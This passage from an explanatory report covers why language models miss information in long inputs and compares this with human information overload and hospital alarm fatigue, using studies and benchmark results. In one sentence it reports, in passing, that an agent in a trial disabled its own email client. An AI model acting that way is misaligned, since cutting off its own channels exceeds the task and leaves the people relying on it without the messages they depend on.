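Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the U to the tasks a model is trained on. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) and a small version of Meta's Llama from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models trained to repeat the whole list did so almost perfectly, usually beginning at the start. Models trained to repeat only the last one to seven items favoured the end. When trained on both tasks, the GPT-2 models recalled the start and end better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but now began its answers from either end.

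Architecture also plays a part in their account. On the whole-list task, a recurrent network, which also reads in order, favoured the start of the list, but T5, a Google model that reads its input in both directions, did not. Trained transformers also tend to put a large weight on the first token even when it means little, which is called an attention sink. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers that had strong sinks, the preference for the start disappeared and recall of whole lists got worse, but recall of the last few items hardly changed.

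The structural theory describes how strongly each token can affect the output, while the training account describes which items a trained model recalls. Influence is already U-shaped in untrained networks. But transformers with the same causal mask recalled whole lists almost perfectly when that was their only task, so uneven influence does not by itself make a model forget the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and retrieval to future work, and Chowdhury does not claim that the bias is impossible to overcome.

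The architecture probably creates the initial bias, and training determines how much of it remains. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) supports this view. At first, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B model predicted answers poorly when the relevant text was 30% to 80% of the way through a long input. Further training on long texts greatly reduced this weakness.

### What the theory leaves out

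The weight formula describes one head in one layer. A model may find a fact if a few heads focus on it, even if most spread their weight widely. Herasimchyk and colleagues average the heads in each layer, which suits a theory of general tendencies but hides the few focused heads. Liu instead measured the eight heads that gave the needed text the most weight in a short input.

Several layers can also divide a search into stages. Suppose an early layer gathers the content of each of the office's 600 messages into that message's last token, and a later layer chooses among those 600 tokens. With an advantage of 12 at both stages, the needed text keeps about 0.99 of the weight, compared with 0.40 if one head chooses among all 240,000 tokens. Trained models may do something similar. Chowdhury found that a trained Qwen2 model was especially sensitive at the boundaries between documents, while an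 untrained one was not. But if the question comes after the mail, the causal mask prevents it from affecting what the early layer gathers, so that layer might leave out a passing remark about headaches in a rent complaint.

Some models use sparse attention, in which a head covers only part of the input. If a head covers the latest 4,000 tokens, a token in that window with an advantage of 12 gets 0.98 of the weight, however long the whole input is. Earlier tokens can affect the result only through other tokens, over several layers. Veličković and colleagues list such local attention among the designs their theorem does not cover. They also list attention whose weights need not add up to 1, though this makes it harder to rank tokens.

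Models that reason or search before answering can change the conditions the formulas assume. A model can copy a relevant line into its reasoning, which puts it near the end of the input. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that adjusting a model's queries while it works on an answer can widen the needed text's advantage, most of all where attention is most diluted. An agent can also reduce the number of distractors by searching the mailbox and reading only the matches, but a search for "gas" would miss the tenant who mentions only headaches.

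## Experiments and field studies of overloaded people

When messages pile up, real people hurry, guess, skip some or walk away, unlike the clerk in the queueing models, who works at the same pace however much mail is waiting. Around 1960 James G. Miller, who directed the Mental Health Research Institute at the University of Michigan, studied overload by showing people arrows on a screen at increasing speed and having them press matching buttons. The amount of information they passed on rose with the speed at first, then levelled off, and usually fell at very high speeds.

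### Miller's curve and the seven responses

Miller (1960), in *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology*, argued that similar curves appear at every level from nerve cells to groups, and that researchers in separate fields kept rediscovering them under different names. Taylor (1971), in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, describes some of the evidence. A cat's nerve cell fired once for each electrical pulse at rates up to 28 pulses a second. At 42 pulses a second it fired for only every second pulse, and at 91 for only every fourth, so its output fell to between 20 and 23 firings a second. At the group level, orders at the American Stock Exchange suddenly quadrupled in 1959, and the exchange's handling of information eventually broke down.

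But curves of the same shape can have different causes. A nerve cell needs a short rest after each pulse, which hardly explains what happened at the exchange. Miller attributed the curve in people to confusion as they tried to keep up. He also measured their limit in Shannon's bits, at between 6 and 40 a second.

By Shannon's measure, choosing among four lights carries more information than choosing between two, so it should take longer. It does at first, but Taylor cites an experiment in which the difference disappeared with enough practice. The psychologist Donald Laming also objected that Shannon's capacity is the best rate achievable with ideal coding of long messages, whereas people in these experiments had to answer each signal at once. People did break down at high speeds, but the experiments don't show that they had exceeded a fixed capacity, so an office can't use a count of bits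 to work out how many messages its clerk can manage.

The fall in output is also less certain than the levelling off. Bergström (1995), in *Information input overload, does it exist?*, had students solve simple arithmetic problems with less and less time for each, some alone and some in groups. Both individuals and groups became confused at a critical speed, but afterwards their output slowly rose again. Bergström concluded that output depends on people's emotional reactions, which Miller's theory had treated too simply. The experiment had only seven samples of individuals and five of groups, so it casts doubt on the theory without disproving it.

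Miller's list of the ways people respond to overload has lasted better than his measure of capacity. All seven have some counterpart in an agent:

| Response | What an overloaded clerk does | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Misses some messages, whatever they contain | A chat product drops the oldest text |
| Error | Reads a message but gets it wrong | The model takes a flat's number from a rival statement |
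| Queueing | Leaves messages for a quieter hour | Mail stays unopened until a later session |
| Filtering | Reads only certain kinds of message | A classifier passes on only certain kinds |
| Approximation | Gives rough answers or sorts into broad groups | Compaction replaces the record with a summary |
| Multiple channels | Shares the mail with colleagues | Several sessions run at once |
| Escape | Leaves the desk or stops taking messages | The agent abandons the task or cuts off its mail |

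Escape is the loosest match, because the agent that disabled its email client in the trial by Shapira and colleagues cut itself off for a reason other than volume.

*Invisible Trade-offs and Visible Consequences* (Hollnagel, 2019), an article for people who work in aviation, puts a similar list of responses in order of severity. People first skim everything. If that isn't enough, they ignore whole categories, and then use fewer categories, in the extreme only two, such as "important" and "unimportant". Next they queue input in the hope of a quieter time. When they recognise that they will never catch up, they drop part of the input for good.

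These shortcuts usually work, which, according to Hollnagel, is why people stop noticing that they take them. A clerk may have ignored messages about boilers for years because they were nearly always routine. An agent's designer can write such a rule down so that a colleague can question it. But nobody writes down what a model overlooks in a message it has read, so those omissions are as hard to notice as the clerk's.

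### When more information makes a decision worse

Miller's subjects had to press buttons quickly, but someone choosing a contractor or judging a complaint may have hours. Management researchers often claim that such decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. The first few facts settle the most important questions, while later ones take time and may distract from the important ones. Few people doubt that decisions improve at first, but the later decline is disputed.

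The best-known early evidence came from shoppers. In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, Jacoby (1974) varied the number of brands and the amount of information about each in an experiment with 192 housewives. A choice counted as correct if the brand best fitted the shopper's own stated preferences. The results tended to confirm that people can use only a limited amount of information effectively.

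The number of brands affects how often shoppers pick the best one, even if nobody is overloaded. Someone who picks blindly finds the best of 4 brands a quarter of the time and the best of 16 about 6% of the time. Counting every fact about every brand as one total load hides this, because it mixes adding brands, which makes the test harder, with adding facts about each brand, which may help the shopper. *More Information Is Better* (Russo, 1974) re-evaluated an earlier experiment by Jacoby's group and argued for the opposite conclusion. According to a later review, *Coping with Information Load* (Rudd and Rudd, 1986), reanalyses and later experiments had indicated that more information generally led consumers to better choices. The shoppers in these studies had no time limit.

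Kevin Keller and Richard Staelin tried in 1987 to separate the amount of information from its quality, and again reported overload. Van Rossen and Johnson replied in *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models* that the same method could have produced similar results even if consumers had an unlimited ability to process information. To mark a choice as wrong, a researcher must know what the shopper would ideally have chosen, and usually estimates this with a linear model, a formula that adds up the product's features. Small errors about each feature can accumulate as features are added, making good choices look like mistakes.

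Studies of other kinds of decisions also had mixed results. Rudd and Rudd found that groups under a heavier load sometimes made worse decisions and sometimes better ones. Only one study of clinical psychologists making diagnoses reported overload, and in most such studies accuracy rose or stayed level as information increased. Studies of managers had conflicting results.

Part of the explanation may be that many early experiments gave participants a fixed amount of material and a fixed time, with no chance to skip any of it. This design let experimenters attribute a fall in performance to the load, which they had set, but it also removed the main way people avoid overload. Rudd and Rudd describe library users who read only recent work, stop after the first few useful items, or ask a colleague instead. The experiments can therefore show what happens to people who must read everything, but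 not how often people who can choose what to read become overloaded.

### Too many options

Other researchers have studied whether people choose less readily, or are less satisfied, when they have more options. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) invited grocery shoppers to taste jams from a display of either 24 or 6. About 3% of those who stopped at the large display later bought a jar, compared with 30% at the small one.

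*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), by Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd, combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found almost no effect of larger selections on average. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, where a positive number means that more options made things worse. Even the upper end of that range is small. However, results varied a great deal between studies, and an average near zero could result from harm in some and benefit in others.

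Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman looked for what makes the difference in *Choice overload* (2015), using 99 observations from 7,202 participants. They found that a large selection is more likely to do harm when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, when people don't know what they want, and when they mainly want to save effort. Once they accounted for these four conditions, the overall effect of a larger selection was significant. So neither Scheibehenne and colleagues' average nor the jam experiment is a good guide to any particular case.

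A clerk searching 150 messages for the word "gas" knows what to look for and may not mind the length of the list. A manager who must choose 5 of 150 "urgent" repairs to do today, from reports that each describe the damage differently, meets most of the four conditions. Both papers are about choosing among options, so they don't show how well people notice a single warning among many messages.

### Interruptions and the design of organisations

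Mail also arrives while people are doing something else. Cheri Speier, Joseph Valacich and Iris Vessey (1999) found in two experiments on decision-making that interruptions improved performance on simple tasks and lowered it on complex ones. The harm on complex tasks grew when interruptions were more frequent or had little to do with the main task. This suggests that a rule such as "pass on every alarm at once" does little harm when the clerk is stamping parking permits, and more when the clerk is working out which of three pipes is leaking.

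Overload is harder to measure in people's actual jobs. Charles O'Reilly (1980) used questionnaires in organisations and found that people who felt overloaded performed worse but were more satisfied than those who felt they had too little information. A survey like this can't show whether overload harmed people's work or whether people who were already struggling asked for more information and then felt overloaded by it. In either case, staff may say they like an agent's long reports even when they feel overloaded and are performing worse.

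Jay Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974) describes how organisations can deal with overload. The more uncertain the work, the more information people must exchange while doing it. Rules and plans cover the expected cases, and managers decide the exceptions. When there are too many exceptions for the managers to handle, an organisation has two remedies, each with two forms.

An organization can reduce its need for information in two ways. It can accept slack, such as longer deadlines or spare stock, so that fewer problems need an immediate decision. If a housing office promises to mend taps within two weeks instead of two days, it needs far fewer messages about rescheduling. It can also create self-contained units. If each estate has a team with its own plumber and budget, that team can settle most problems without asking anyone else.

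Or it can raise its capacity to handle information. It can do this by investing in systems that carry information up to the people who decide, which is where an agent that reads the mail would usually fit. It can also let people at the same level deal with each other directly, so that a clerk who hears of a gas leak calls the engineer instead of going through a manager.

Galbraith also held that an organisation which chooses none of these options ends up with the first anyway, because it falls behind and its standards slip. His work is a design framework, not an experiment, and it doesn't estimate how much each option helps. But it draws attention to remedies that someone shopping for an AI agent could easily overlook. If half of an office's mail comes from people asking when the plumber is coming, a reliable appointment would prevent more messages than any filter could sort.

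### Alarms in hospitals

Hospitals offer the most detailed records of people who receive too many warnings. In 2010 a patient at a prominent medical centre died after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators said one contributing cause was alarm fatigue, in which staff respond less to alarms because so many are false or unimportant.

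Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

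Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 heart rhythm alarms of six types, all of which the hospital considered important enough to be audible. They compared each alarm with the patient's other signals. For example, an alarm that the heart had stopped was false if blood pressure hadn't fallen. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. Even among 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

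Some of these alarms came from how people had set up the equipment. The manufacturer had set alarms for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, to appear silently, but the hospital had made them beep, even for patients whose rhythm was always irregular. Other false alarms arose when the heartbeat looked weak in some of the monitor's electrical readings but was clear in others. Drew and colleagues recommended that monitors use all the available readings, and that alarms for atrial fibrillation sound only when it starts or stops.

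They say they counted silent messages because a trivial one can be the first sign that the warning system is about to stop working. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can disturb the signal and trigger the message "Artifact". If the disturbance continues, the monitor stops checking the heart rhythm altogether, even for lethal changes. It then sounds an alarm, which is one more among the 187.

The study is strong evidence about the alarms the monitors produced, since it included every patient in those units. But it covered only one hospital and one make of monitor. It also didn't record how nurses responded, so its count of false alarms can show that staff had good reason to stop responding, but not that they did.

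*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used records of written alerts rather than sounds. The study followed 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York for three and a half years. Their software showed them 1,266,325 reminders, such as to offer a vaccine, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

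Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians might have too much to sort through at one time, or they might gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen for months. The first explanation fitted the data better. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were a further 10% less likely to accept it for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

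If the 30% drop with each added reminder were purely an effect of volume, adding reminders would soon reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit, or 0.6 per visit on average. With four reminders, the rate falls to 14% and the average to 0.56. With six, the average is only 0.41. This is the shape of Miller's curve, although the clinician may simply be declining bad advice.

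To test the second explanation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the month each was introduced. Only the flu vaccination reminder peaked early and then declined, and by late in the season more patients have already been vaccinated. Six reminders are too few to rule out the effect, and they cite another study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

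The study can't prove that volume caused the refusals. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had sicker patients, for whom more of the advice was wrong. Clinicians who received more drug warnings also accepted more of their other reminders, which suggests some hidden difference of this kind. The study also didn't check which refusals were mistakes. A doctor who dismisses a warning about a drug the patient has taken safely for years is probably right.

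Randomised trials can rule out such hidden differences. Ancker and colleagues describe one in which each additional public health message per week lowered recipients' odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. This is good evidence that volume itself harms at least memory, but weaker evidence about whether people would act on a message while it was in front of them.

### Evidence on remedies

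In *Dealing with information overload* (2023), Miriam Arnold, Mascha Goldschmitt and Thomas Rigotti reviewed 87 studies, field reports and conceptual papers on preventing overload at work. They found many proposals for changing people's habits and for redesigning their work, but the evidence for these proposals varied in strength.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, covers three ways hospitals can reduce alert fatigue. They can rank alerts by severity, require clinicians to give a reason for dismissing severe ones, or use machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular clinician tends to dismiss. Single-site studies have shown that each method is feasible, but a feasible method may not be effective. The third is also risky because if a doctor has wrongly dismissed one kind of warning for years,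 the software may learn to hide it.

Removing useless alerts is the simplest approach, and there is some evidence that it helps. Ancker and colleagues report that pharmacists at one children's hospital overrode 93% of drug alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The remaining alerts were better, but the pharmacists were not necessarily more attentive, because removing enough bad alerts lowers the share overridden even if everyone responds to each kind of alert exactly as before.

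The timing and grouping of alerts may matter as much as their number. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared just as they opened a patient's record for another reason. One wanted a new alert, sent once when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend much of their time keeping track of that. Interviews can't show how common a problem is, but they can reveal needs that counts of dismissed alerts miss.

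New monitoring can also bring alert overload to places that didn't have it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4, though these counts don't show how large the effects were. Staff in some hospitals deliberately turned alarms off because earlier experience had worn them out.

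### How far agents resemble overloaded people

The usual argument for giving the mailbox to an agent is that people tire and learn to ignore alarms, while an operator can restart a model or run a hundred copies of it. This is partly right. A model is no more tired at its thousandth message of the day than at its first, provided that it starts both with the same context. Working at night does not tire it either, and nothing in the research on transformers corresponds to the confusion and emotional reactions that Bergström observed.

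But the hospital evidence suggests that tiredness matters less than the argument assumes. Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the number of patients and little sign that reminders became less effective over time. A survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), likewise found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though a survey this small could easily miss one. Responses in Ancker and colleagues' New York study were worse when there were more alerts per visit and when a larger share were repeats. Both are properties of the input, which restarting an agent does not change. If only one warning in nine is real, the restarted agent must still identify it.

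Restarting an agent also erases useful experience. A nurse learns that a certain monitor sounds whenever the patient moves, and a clerk learns that the caretaker's reports are reliable. The designer can save such lessons in a file for the next session, but the file can also preserve bad habits. Among the New York clinicians, those who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed its repeats for that patient 88% of the time. An agent that records "alarm in flat 12, false again" may dismiss the next alarm there too, even after a restart, if it reads the note. When people change jobs or go on holiday, someone else takes over and can judge the alarm afresh.

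Copying an AI agent works well for clearing a queue, and few offices could match it by hiring, but copies are less useful as a safeguard against mistakes. If five clerks each missed one disguised warning in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, all five would miss the same warning only about once in 3,000 times. Five copies of one model with the same instructions may well be misled by the same wording, and if they always were, all five would miss the same warning one time in five. Real clerks share training and habits too, so their mistakes are never wholly unrelated, but they do differ from one another. In New York, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug warning, even after Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how ill their patients were.

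Critics complained that Miller and his successors treated participants as passive receivers who couldn't choose what to read. In this respect, the old experiments fit agents better than people, because a standard transformer is much closer to a passive receiver. An agent can choose what to read only if its designer gives it the tools, and only before the text is in its context.

The comparison also leaves out the staff who act on the agent's flags. Restarting or copying the agent does not help them, and if it flags too much, they are in the same position as the nurses.

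## Controlled tests of language models on long inputs

Researchers test how well a model uses a long input by keeping the question the same and changing the text around the answer. Results published between 2023 and 2026 range from near-total failure to a perfect score, partly because models improved greatly and partly because the tests demand different abilities. The easiest tests only require a model to find one stated fact. Others require it to choose between conflicting statements, combine many items, or carry out a long task in which every step adds text.

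### Lost in the middle

The best-known early test comes from *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023). They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, they gave the model 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search program rated most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers then varied the position of the passage with the answer.

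| What the model received | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Only the right passage | 88.3% | 76.1% |
| 20 passages, right one first | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 20 passages, right one tenth | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 20 passages, right one last | 63.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse when the passage containing the answer was tenth of 20 than when it had no passages at all. The passages totaled about 3,000 tokens, or seven of the housing office's messages, which is not long by today's standards. A version of the model with a context window four times as large scored almost the same at every position, so the larger window did not help the model use its input better.

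The figures also show that similar passages reduce accuracy, a finding that has held up better than the famous U-shape. Claude 1.3's accuracy varied by only about four points with the position of the right passage, but it fell by at least 16 points when 19 similar passages were added. Replacing the similar passages with random ones raised every model's accuracy, though accuracy was still lowest when the right passage was in the middle.

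In a simpler test, the model received up to 300 pairs of random codes and had to return the partner of a given code. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, while the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the larger context window fell to 45.6% when the correct pair was at the worst position in the list. When the question appeared before the list as well as after it, the same GPT model got every answer right. This is consistent with the causal mask, which lets a model use the question while processing the pairs only if the question comes first. Repeating the question hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, where the model had to judge which passage answered it. An agent reads its standing instructions before the mail, so it can use them to check each message for the hazards they name, but not for hazards they leave out.

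Nelson Liu and colleagues also let a search program choose the passages, so the answer might be missing. Supplying 50 passages instead of 20 made it more likely that the answer was included, but improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5%.

### Eighteen models in 2025

By 2025 the position effect had largely disappeared from simple searches. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has some interest in the result. It hid a sentence, called a needle, in a long run of essays or scientific papers. It tried 11 positions and 8 input lengths and found no notable difference between positions. Accuracy still fell as the input grew, and how quickly it fell depended on the needle and the surrounding text.

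Accuracy fell faster with input length when the question and the needle were less alike in meaning. The stronger models could match even the loosest pairs on short inputs, so the pairs were not too hard in themselves. In the housing office, a request for "reports of gas" is much closer in meaning to "I can smell gas" than to "everyone here feels better when we go out". The test suggests that a longer mailbox would reduce a model's chance of finding the second message more than its chance of finding the first.

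Models also did worse when the input contained sentences similar to the answer. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had got from a college classmate. Chroma added up to four distractors, such as advice from a professor, or advice from a classmate that the narrator no longer believed. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further. Some did more harm than others, and these differences grew as the input got longer. A careful reader could reject all four, so they were not quite rival statements. When models failed, the GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer, while the Claude models more often said that they could find no answer. For a gas leak, the second failure is much better, because the staff then know to look for themselves.

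All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. This is surprising because a needle ought to stand out more in a coherent essay than in a jumble. Chroma doesn't know the reason, but the result means that two inputs with the same length, subject and even words can differ in difficulty.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about past conversations. The full history averaged 113,000 tokens, but only about 300 were needed for the answer. Every model did better when it was given only the relevant parts, and reasoning before answering reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomatoes, it replied that the history did not give the dates, even though they were there.

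A word's position still mattered when the model had to write a long answer. Chroma asked models to copy a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the series. The models placed the different word correctly most often when it was near the start. According to hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), notes on a talk by Chroma's Kelly Hong, Claude Sonnet 4 did best at copying, while GPT-4.1 did best at finding the needle.

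### Whether length alone does harm

Chroma kept each question fixed and concluded that the length of the input caused the decline. But a longer input also contains more things that a model might mistake for the answer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming into the facts and the question, then put up to about 30,000 tokens of essays between the two parts.

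The researchers first checked that the models could still find the facts by asking for an exact copy. With 30,000 tokens of input, the small model Llama 3.1 8B copied the facts perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. This is weaker evidence than the phrase "perfect retrieval" suggests, because the copying was a separate request, and a model that can copy a passage when told to may still overlook it while solving a problem. In one of the paper's examples, though, the model wrote that x1 is 100 and that x2 equals x1, and then wrote that it had no value for x2.

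Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces. Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7% on every task. The larger commercial models of the time mostly did much better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost one point on general knowledge and seven on school arithmetic, and Gemini 2.0 gained six on arithmetic. A Claude model dropped from 82.2% to 14.6% on general knowledge. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so the drop probably has a cause other than weaker reasoning, perhaps answers in an unexpected form.

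Finally, Du and colleagues hid the filler from the two small models with a mask that gave it no attention weight. The facts and the question kept the position numbers they would have had with the filler there. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama still lost between 20 and 50 points, depending on the task, and Mistral between 8 and 34. They concluded that length alone lowers performance, even with nothing to distract the model.

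Yinuo Liu disputes this for the task of finding a fact. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler text and asked models for the river's code. When the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, four of five small models kept an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00 up to 4,000 tokens. One of the four, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed above 0.95 up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was other sentences about secret codes, Qwen's accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 tokens and above.

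Nearly all of this loss came from rival statements that gave the river a different code. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens with no rival statements, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00, even though the filler had the same form. With at least one rival, it was 0.25 to 0.52. But nothing in the text marks which code is right, so even a perfect reader given two different codes can only guess, and will be right half the time. At 32,000 tokens the average input had about 50 rivals, so a guess would be right about one time in 50. The experiment shows convincingly that contradictions can ruin an answer in a way that neutral text does not, but it doesn't show how well a model resolves a contradiction when it has reason to prefer one side.

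The case against masking is stronger. When Liu hid 32,000 tokens of neutral filler from Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell to about 0.5, but the same filler barely reduced accuracy when left visible. Hiding useless text should not make a task harder. Masking probably causes the drop by leaving a gap in the position numbers. In training, each token's number is one higher than the last, but here the numbers jump by thousands. Du and colleagues themselves link their result to position biases that models acquire in training, so they and Liu disagree less about the cause than about whether to call it an effect of length.

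Liu also compared kinds of filler on the general-knowledge questions, again with Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Filler, about 4,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank spaces | 36.0% |

Blank space did by far the most damage of any filler, although it looks the most harmless. Both of Du and colleagues' attempts to remove distraction therefore gave the models input that probably caused problems of its own.

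The essays in their first experiment were ordinary visible prose unrelated to the problems, and Llama still lost much of its accuracy. Liu's tests don't account for this loss, because they used simpler filler and, on general knowledge, stopped at 4,000 tokens of visible text. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. The evidence favours competition over length as the reason models fail to find a fact. Whether length hurts reasoning about facts already found is still open, and the evidence that it does comes mainly from small models that were already dated in 2025.

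Du and colleagues recommend having the model copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new input that contains only the copy and the question. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's arithmetic score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The advice works whether the problem is length or competition from other text, but the gain doesn't show which one it was, because the new input reduces both.

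### Taking out only the distractors

Another way to study the matter is to start with a long input and shorten it. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, points out that researchers often do this by cutting out the middle, which may remove the answer too. One of the tests, BABILong, scatters simple facts about people, rooms and objects through the text of old books. The model then has to say, for example, where the milk is. After a blind cut to a quarter of the length, fewer than 1% of the inputs still had all their facts. Arjmandi compared this with a cut that removed only the book text:

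| Model | Full input | Quarter kept, blind cut | Quarter kept, facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

Removing distractors clearly helped the two weaker models and made no measurable difference to the stronger two. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve. Opus 4.7 scored 0.72, which left plenty of room, although Arjmandi says it did not. The detailed results suggest that the shortened input still contained enough book text to hurt Opus. On questions that require two facts, Opus scored 0.90 with no book text, 0.40 with an input of 32,000 tokens, and 0.35 when that input was cut to 8,000. This evidence is tentative because there were only 20 questions at each length.

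Apparent distractors can also be useful. In a test with long conversations, Sonnet 4.6 did slightly but significantly worse after Arjmandi removed every exchange that the answer did not need. Arjmandi thinks the removed exchanges had supplied some context. A filter for the housing office could make the same mistake if it deleted a tenant's earlier, harmless message about a new boiler.

These inputs were fairly short, with a median of about 7,000 tokens for BABILong and 68,000 for the longest test. The scores for Haiku and Sonnet are surprisingly low, given that a quarter of the BABILong inputs had no book text. The marking required an exact match on the first line of the answer, so some answers may have been marked wrong only because of their format.

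### Finding the right item in a million tokens

Simple searches no longer challenge the best models, so developers use harder ones. In OpenAI's MRCR v2, the model reads a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times and gets a different answer each time. The model must then reproduce one particular answer, such as the third. The eight-needle version has eight such answers, and only their order distinguishes the right one from the other seven. The score is the average similarity between the model's text and the original answer, not the percentage of questions answered correctly.

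OpenAI gives these scores for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Length of the conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra made no errors in the shorter conversations and few in the longer ones. The 2023 results therefore no longer show a limit of current models, at least for finding an item that the question identifies exactly.

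*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result, which seems to contradict this. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash a collection of short documents and asked it to name the one that best answered a question. It chose correctly 95.0% of the time with 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens), but only 16.2% of the time with 10,000 documents (about a million tokens).

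However, the larger collections also contained more near misses for each question. For each of 400 questions, the researchers had added 24 of these, which were documents that a search program rated as very similar to the question. The smaller collections contained all 400 right answers and a random selection of the other documents, so at 500 documents, fewer than one question in four had even one of its own near misses in the input. At 10,000, every question had all 24.

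A conventional search program helps to separate the two causes because it compares the question with each document individually and so never processes a long input. Its accuracy fell almost as far as Gemini's, from 95.5% to 20.2%. Most of Gemini's decline is therefore probably also due to the many documents in the large collection that look like good answers. Some of these may be good answers that are marked wrong, since the test accepts only one document per question. On another set of questions, the search program still got 79.5% right with 10,000 documents.

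Length did cause a collapse in a small model that Gollapudi and colleagues trained. The model matched the search program at 500 documents but scored 0.2% at 10,000, as the attention weight on the right document shrank. Changes to the model's attention raised its score to about 20%, which again matched the search program. Fixing this dilution restored only the accuracy lost to it, and the near misses remained.

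The Gemini and GPT-6 Astra results don't conflict, because the tasks were different. The models were different too, so the results can't be compared directly. A model can find "the third answer" by keeping count, but to find "the document that best answers this" it has to judge every plausible candidate. The housing office has both kinds of task. It might need to look up what flat 12 wrote on Tuesday, or to decide which of today's messages most needs an engineer when dozens of messages about boilers look plausible.

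An agent also needs a rule for resolving conflicts between messages. Suppose one message reports a smell of gas in flat 21 and another, an hour later, in flat 12. The second may correct the first, or there may be two leaks. Liu cites earlier work in which the rule was that the latest value counts, but the models' accuracy fell steadily toward zero as outdated values accumulated. The eight-needle scores suggest that the best current models would do far better with such a rule. But the agent can't use a rule of that kind to work out whether there is one leak or two, so the safe response is to send someone to both flats.

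### Combining many items

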